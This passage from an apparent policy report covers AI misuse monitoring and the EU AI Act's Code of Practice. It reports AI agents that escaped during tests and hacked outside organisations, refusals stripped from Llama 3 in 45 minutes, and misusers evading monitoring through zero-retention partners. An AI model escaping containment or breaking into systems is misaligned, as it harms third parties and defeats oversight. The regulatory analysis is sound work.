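A provider can detect more problems if it reads more of its users' conversations, but users then have less privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and their employers' secrets. Clio's design reduces how much of this analysts see, and in an audit of 5,000 conversations, Anthropic found no private information in the final summaries. But Clio cannot mathematically guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from such summaries. The versions of Clio that are best at catching misuse protect users' privacy least, because staff can trace the results to an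 account.

Much business use is harder to monitor. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results. Anthropic also ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their conversations. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want such terms, but people trying to hide misuse also have reason to want them.

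In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more harmful. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform normally hid the content of its traffic by sending it through a zero-retention service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners. The operator also began using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to offer such abilities safely.

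Criminals can also use an honest customer's account, and checking who holds the account does not help much when they do. In another case, a group stole an API key (the code that identifies a paying customer's software) from a company it had hacked, and used the key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

The company that runs the model also controls what everyone else learns. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts posing at least a medium risk rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of their study. They suggest that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the figures don't measure how common such misuse is on Claude or other models.

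A company that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds can appear worse than one that doesn't look, so outsiders need a way to tell them apart. Vadlamani and colleagues note that no single group has complete information, because internal teams have the deepest access while users and independent researchers often see failures that never appeared in the company's tests. An auditor could connect the internal and external perspectives by sampling the company's alerts, checking how staff handled them, and submitting test cases to see whether the monitors detect them. Embedded assessors would be well placed to do this without making users' conversations public.

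In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) make the simpler request that providers disclose whom they supply with models, or at least release enough information for researchers to find out. If researchers knew that hospitals or courts used a model, they would know which harms to look for, even if they never saw a conversation.

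### After people download the weights

The developer of an open-weight model can't log the use of downloaded copies or force anyone to install a fix. If such a model had the same fault as the GPT-4o update, many users would install a corrected version anyway, because few people want a chatbot that gives them bad advice, but someone misusing the model has no reason to install a fix.

Some evidence remains, and each kind has its own gaps.

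| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that host the model for customers | Suspicious requests and accounts, if they keep records and look | All use on private machines |
| Download counts and public derivatives | Which models are popular and how quickly altered versions spread | How many people use a model, and what for |
| Flaw reports and incident databases | What kinds of failure and harm occur | How often they occur and, in many cases, which model was involved |
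| Records of closed-model providers | Projects whose builders also used a closed model | Anyone who used only open models |

Hosts are the most useful of these, because they can monitor customers much as the developer of a closed model does. Raman and colleagues count both hosts and sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, as providers, so their call for disclosure applies to both. A distribution site could publish which industries and countries download a model most, which would help researchers study fairness but would rarely expose a criminal.

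A flaw report about an open-weight model is useful to everyone who runs it, because every unmodified copy has the same weights. If a researcher shows that a popular model gives dangerous advice on drug doses, every clinic using it can test its own copy.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for the state-backed group in the espionage case to use Claude when it could have used a private model that no American company was watching. She suggested that the group may have wanted people to notice. The group may also have chosen Claude because it was better at the work. If so, closed models' advantage will shrink as open models improve, and the most careful attackers will be the first to leave monitored services.

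Anthropic's September report includes people who used both Claude and privately run models. A Chinese defence researcher was building software to plan attacks on air defences and connected it to a model on a private network. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic learned of the platform only because the consultant had used Claude to write the software. It banned the account, but the finished platform runs on local models, so the ban did not stop the intelligence service from using it.

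## The EU's Code of Practice: evaluator access and monitoring as legal duties

Anthropic voluntarily published most of what is known about misuse of Claude. The European Union, however, legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of those models and to report serious incidents. A Code of Practice from July 2025 spells out these duties, with rules on outside evaluators and on monitoring after release. The Code is voluntary, so developers can also try to meet their legal duties in other ways.

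### The dispute over models and their uses

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. By late 2022 the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, wanted to add rules on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity.

In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022), Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued that such rules would not work, because a language model might be used to search legal documents, grade essays or detect abusive messages, and designing it well cannot guarantee that it will work fairly in each case. Engler wanted the duties to fall on the company that applies the model. In return, a developer that sold its model for uses such as hiring, medicine or education would have to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its data and training. The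 customer could then test the model inside the finished product as often as it liked, which is expensive through an API that charges by the amount of data.

The Mozilla Foundation thought that neither a model's developer nor the company using the model could carry all the duties, and wanted each to take on those it could fulfil. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) gives the example of an employer that asks job applicants for writing samples and fine-tunes another company's model to summarise them. The developer does not know about this use and cannot test the model for it, while the employer has never seen the training data it would have to document. Mozilla would have exempted developers who released open-source models non-commercially, provided they published the information others needed to comply.

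Engler's plan is better suited to regulating commercial products than to preventing misuse. He conceded that it did nothing about harassment or fake intimate images, and that distributing more copies of models to more companies would probably make such problems slightly worse. He also thought that no rule about models could prevent them. This is largely true of fake images, but the argument is weaker when applied to advanced hacking, because a test before release can show how much a model would help an attacker.

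### What the Act requires before release

The final Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for companies that use AI in high-risk areas such as hiring, and another for "providers" of general-purpose models, the companies that put them on the market. The strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means large-scale risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

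Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider does not need a certificate from an outside body before release.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider should decide whether to develop, release or use a model. The provider must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people. For each, it defines measurable levels of danger in advance and adds a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

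The provider then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must justify the decision, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. The report is normally due by the day of release, but if the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days later and a shorter one in the meantime. For an open-weight model, officials might get the full report three weeks after people start downloading the weights.

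The Code handles later changes to a model better than a single audit at launch would. If a provider deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier justification, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. It must also normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. But the provider has to recognise that a change matters. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering GPT-4o update because its tests had not measured flattery.

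### How the Code took shape and who signed it

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months, according to their statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute. Some rules became looser during the drafting. An early draft would have made companies report every six months on whether they were following their own safety rules, and would have given evaluators largely unrestricted access on request. Industry objected to both. The final Code normally requires that assessment only once a year, and evaluators' access only has to be "adequate". Between those two versions, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mainly simplified the structure and added details.

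CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Following the chapter does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other suitable ways.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported, and the leading Chinese developers were not among the first signatories. The Act still applies to the non-signatories when they offer models in the EU, but they have not promised to follow the Code's rules on evaluators. Several of them are major publishers of open-weight models, for which a check before release matters most.

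### Independent evaluators and the two exceptions

Under the Code, a provider must have independent outsiders evaluate its model before release, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators must not depend on the provider financially or take direction from it on their conclusions. They also need relevant expertise, good information security and an agreement to protect trade secrets.

A provider can skip this step if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and must have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The reference model can be one that has been through the Code's full process, or one that was on the market before the Code came out, as long as the provider knows enough about that earlier model and has no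 reason to think its risks unacceptable.

This exception saves effort on minor releases, but a model that advances the frontier should rarely qualify. A company would also struggle to use a closed model as the reference for an open-weight one, even if their scores matched, because users can remove the open model's safeguards.

The other exception is for a provider that looks for qualified evaluators early and cannot find any. A public call that stays open for 20 business days would count as a search. The provider may then release the model without an outside evaluator, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk and explain to the AI Office why it had none. Since few organisations can do this work, the exception could become important. It could also benefit a company that offers evaluators terms so poor that nobody accepts, unless the AI Office examines those terms.

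The Code says evaluators should get enough computing power, staff support and information for the task, but it does not set a fixed level of access. "As appropriate", they should also get the model's reasoning, its internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most evaluations, which is more than METR had for GPT-5.

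Much depends on the word "appropriate", which the Code's glossary allows a provider to satisfy through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The glossary defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best at the time. If most providers gave evaluators a week, one of them could argue that a week was appropriate. Charnock and colleagues criticise the Code for not making clear what the word means in practice, and designed their three access levels to match the three standards in the glossary.

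The rules on the tests themselves are stricter. Evaluations must be at least state of the art, and testers must match the skill of the attackers they are worried about, fine-tuning the model if necessary. A provider planning to publish weights would struggle to meet this standard without a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

Providers must attach any available reports from outside evaluators to their own report, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. In principle, this removes the kind of veto that OpenAI had over METR's accounts. But the rule is subject to existing confidentiality obligations, and a company can write broad ones into an evaluator's contract before the work begins.

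### Monitoring, outside researchers and incident reports

The Code also requires providers to gather information after release about what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. They can do this through user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, or work with independent researchers. They can also monitor code repositories, known malware and public forums, which is possible even when people run the model on their own machines.

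Providers must also give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must also be able to see the model's reasoning where available. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Providers may choose the evaluators, but they must publish their criteria for assessing applications. Publishing a model's weights is one acceptable way to provide access.

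These evaluators get much of the protection that Longpre and other researchers proposed as a safe harbour. The provider may not sue them, close their accounts or otherwise retaliate over their tests or findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. For example, they may not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse private data, and they must follow the provider's procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure may delay publication by no more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk. These promises don't cover researchers the provider has not selected, so the Code protects fewer people than a general safe harbour would.

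When a model contributes to serious harm, the provider must send a first report to the AI Office within a fixed time.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

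The same deadlines apply if the provider has good reason to suspect that its model caused the incident. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The deadline runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved, so a company that notices slowly can still report on time. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI connected its models to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, and a five-day deadline would have expired on July 25. Better monitoring would have helped Hugging Face more than a shorter deadline.

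### Who answers for a derivative

The Act's main text does not settle who is responsible for a general-purpose model after another company fine-tunes it. Under a sentence in the preamble, anyone who modifies a model has duties only for the modification. In *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down* (2024), Luca Bertuzzi reports that officials added this sentence in technical meetings after the political agreement. Until then, companies that fine-tune models had believed the rules would not apply to them. An official who worked on the text told him it contained many hidden surprises.

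The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) try to clarify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. This happens only if the change is significant for the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The main sign of a significant change is that the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the guidelines are not binding but will guide enforcement.

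For a model at the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, one third is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the top speed of an Nvidia H100, would need 106 years to do that many, at a cost of about $1.85 million if each chip-hour costs $2. Volkov removed refusals from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes. In that time, the same chip could perform at most 2.7 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold.

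The result is similar for much smaller models. The smallest training run among the examples in the guidelines used 7.5 × 10^22 operations, and a third of that is about 9,000 times the most Volkov's run could have used. A company that spent millions retraining a model might cross the threshold, but someone who removed its refusals would use far too little compute to do so.

The Commission intended to exempt most fine-tuning. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and a spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". The exemption is reasonable for a company that trains a model to sort invoices. But the rule is based on how much computing power the modifier used, and a modification that uses very little computing power can make a model much more dangerous.

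*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains how modifying a model affects responsibility. The table combines this with Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

| Who modifies the model | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|
| The original provider | The original provider, since the result counts as the same model |
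| Another company, with more than one third of the original computing power | That company, for its modification; it also has the Article 55 duties if the original had systemic risk |
| Another company, with less | Not stated, but by implication the original provider |
| Another company, with less, if it sells the result under its own name | Probably that company |

The third case covers nearly all derivatives. If Orrick's reading is right, a provider remains responsible for changes it did not make and may not know about. The firm recommends contracts that require customers to report their modifications, allow audits and cover any resulting fines. A company that sells access to its model can ask for these terms, but Google cannot ask them of everyone who made one of the 82,506 derivatives of its models on Hugging Face.

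The guidelines also leave open whether several small modifications by the same company count together. Bertuzzi expected the AI Office to lack the staff to monitor everyone who fine-tunes a model. He thought the office would probably concentrate on the largest providers and perhaps test samples of modified models.

### A test based on consequences

In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (December 2025), the law professor Philipp Hacker and the management professor Matthias Holweg argue that computing power alone is a poor test. They cite emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of fine-tuning on one task can make a model behave badly on others. Some risky changes require no training, such as connecting a model to a new collection of documents or changing its standing instructions.

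One example is an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech from the website 4chan. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the new model. The original developer did not make the change, the organisation would not be a provider, and the Act's rules for high-risk uses do not normally cover a chatbot.

Hacker and Holweg consider treating every modification as significant until tests show otherwise. They think this would fit the Act's focus on risk but be too demanding for small companies. They instead propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a short, structured check of what could go wrong. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the check revealed a major new risk. The stricter Article 55 duties would apply only if the new risk was systemic.

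Hacker and Holweg would not use this for every danger. Suppose a factory connects a model to an outdated maintenance manual, and a worker is hurt. Tests of the model might miss the error, because they would compare its answers with the same manual. Hacker and Holweg would normally leave such cases to liability law, which gives the factory a reason to choose the right manual. Connecting a model to documents from a nuclear regulator could be different, because the possible harm is much greater. They also argue that a company should count as a model's manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive if it substantially modifies the model. The company might then have to pay for harm from defects.

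Hacker and Holweg fix the most obvious fault in the guideline, since removing a model's refusals would count as significant even if it cost $2.50. Their check would work less well for accidental damage. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary, helpful answers, harmful replies became much more common. A company checking that training data would probably have found nothing to worry about. It would have needed to test the safety of the modified model, which Hacker and Holweg also recommend as part of joint testing by the original developer and the modifier.

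Neither rule would do much about someone who uploads an altered model anonymously. A clearer legal duty would mainly help with identifiable companies that have customers and something to lose.

### Open-source models

The Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model freely. Orrick explains that the Commission will accept reasonable licence terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. A developer could lose the exemption if its licence demanded audits or reports from everyone who modified the model.

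These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. A near-frontier model such as Kimi K3 would therefore have the same Article 55 duties as a closed model if its developer put it on the EU market. This is right, because publishing a model's weights does not make its dangerous abilities safer.

An open-weight developer can carry out the Code's duties before release, and the Code lists staged access among its examples of safety measures. Some later duties are much harder to meet. Under the Code, a provider that finds a risk unacceptable should restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, but it cannot do this with copies people have already downloaded.

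The Code's security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Once K3's weights were public, the Code no longer required other signatories to protect models weaker than K3 against theft. This makes some sense, since a thief would gain little, but it means one company's decision to publish its weights can relax the rules for other signatories.

### Enforcement and the research exemption

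The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information and access to models, order a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. These powers put the Commission's AI Office in a much stronger position than a private evaluator.

The Commission had begun to use the first of these powers by early October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents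 that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month, though the decision could slip to January. Officials wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

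The main legal obstacle is that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Code gives the Commission some support, because its signatories, among them both companies, recognised that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But a voluntary code cannot widen the law. The Commission may have a better argument in the exemption itself, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world, although lawmakers were probably thinking of planned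 trials rather than accidents.

The answer could also differ between models. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was releasing to customers that summer. The Commission could argue that a provider's duty to manage the risks of a model it sells also covers its own tests of that model. This argument would be much weaker for the research model behind the other agents, because OpenAI never planned to put it on the market.

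The question affects other developers too. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test (Joana Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). If the exemption covers all such tests, the Act's safety duties will not apply to unreleased models used only for research, however capable they are. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring companies to contain and monitor highly capable models during tests, while keeping the exemption for ordinary research.
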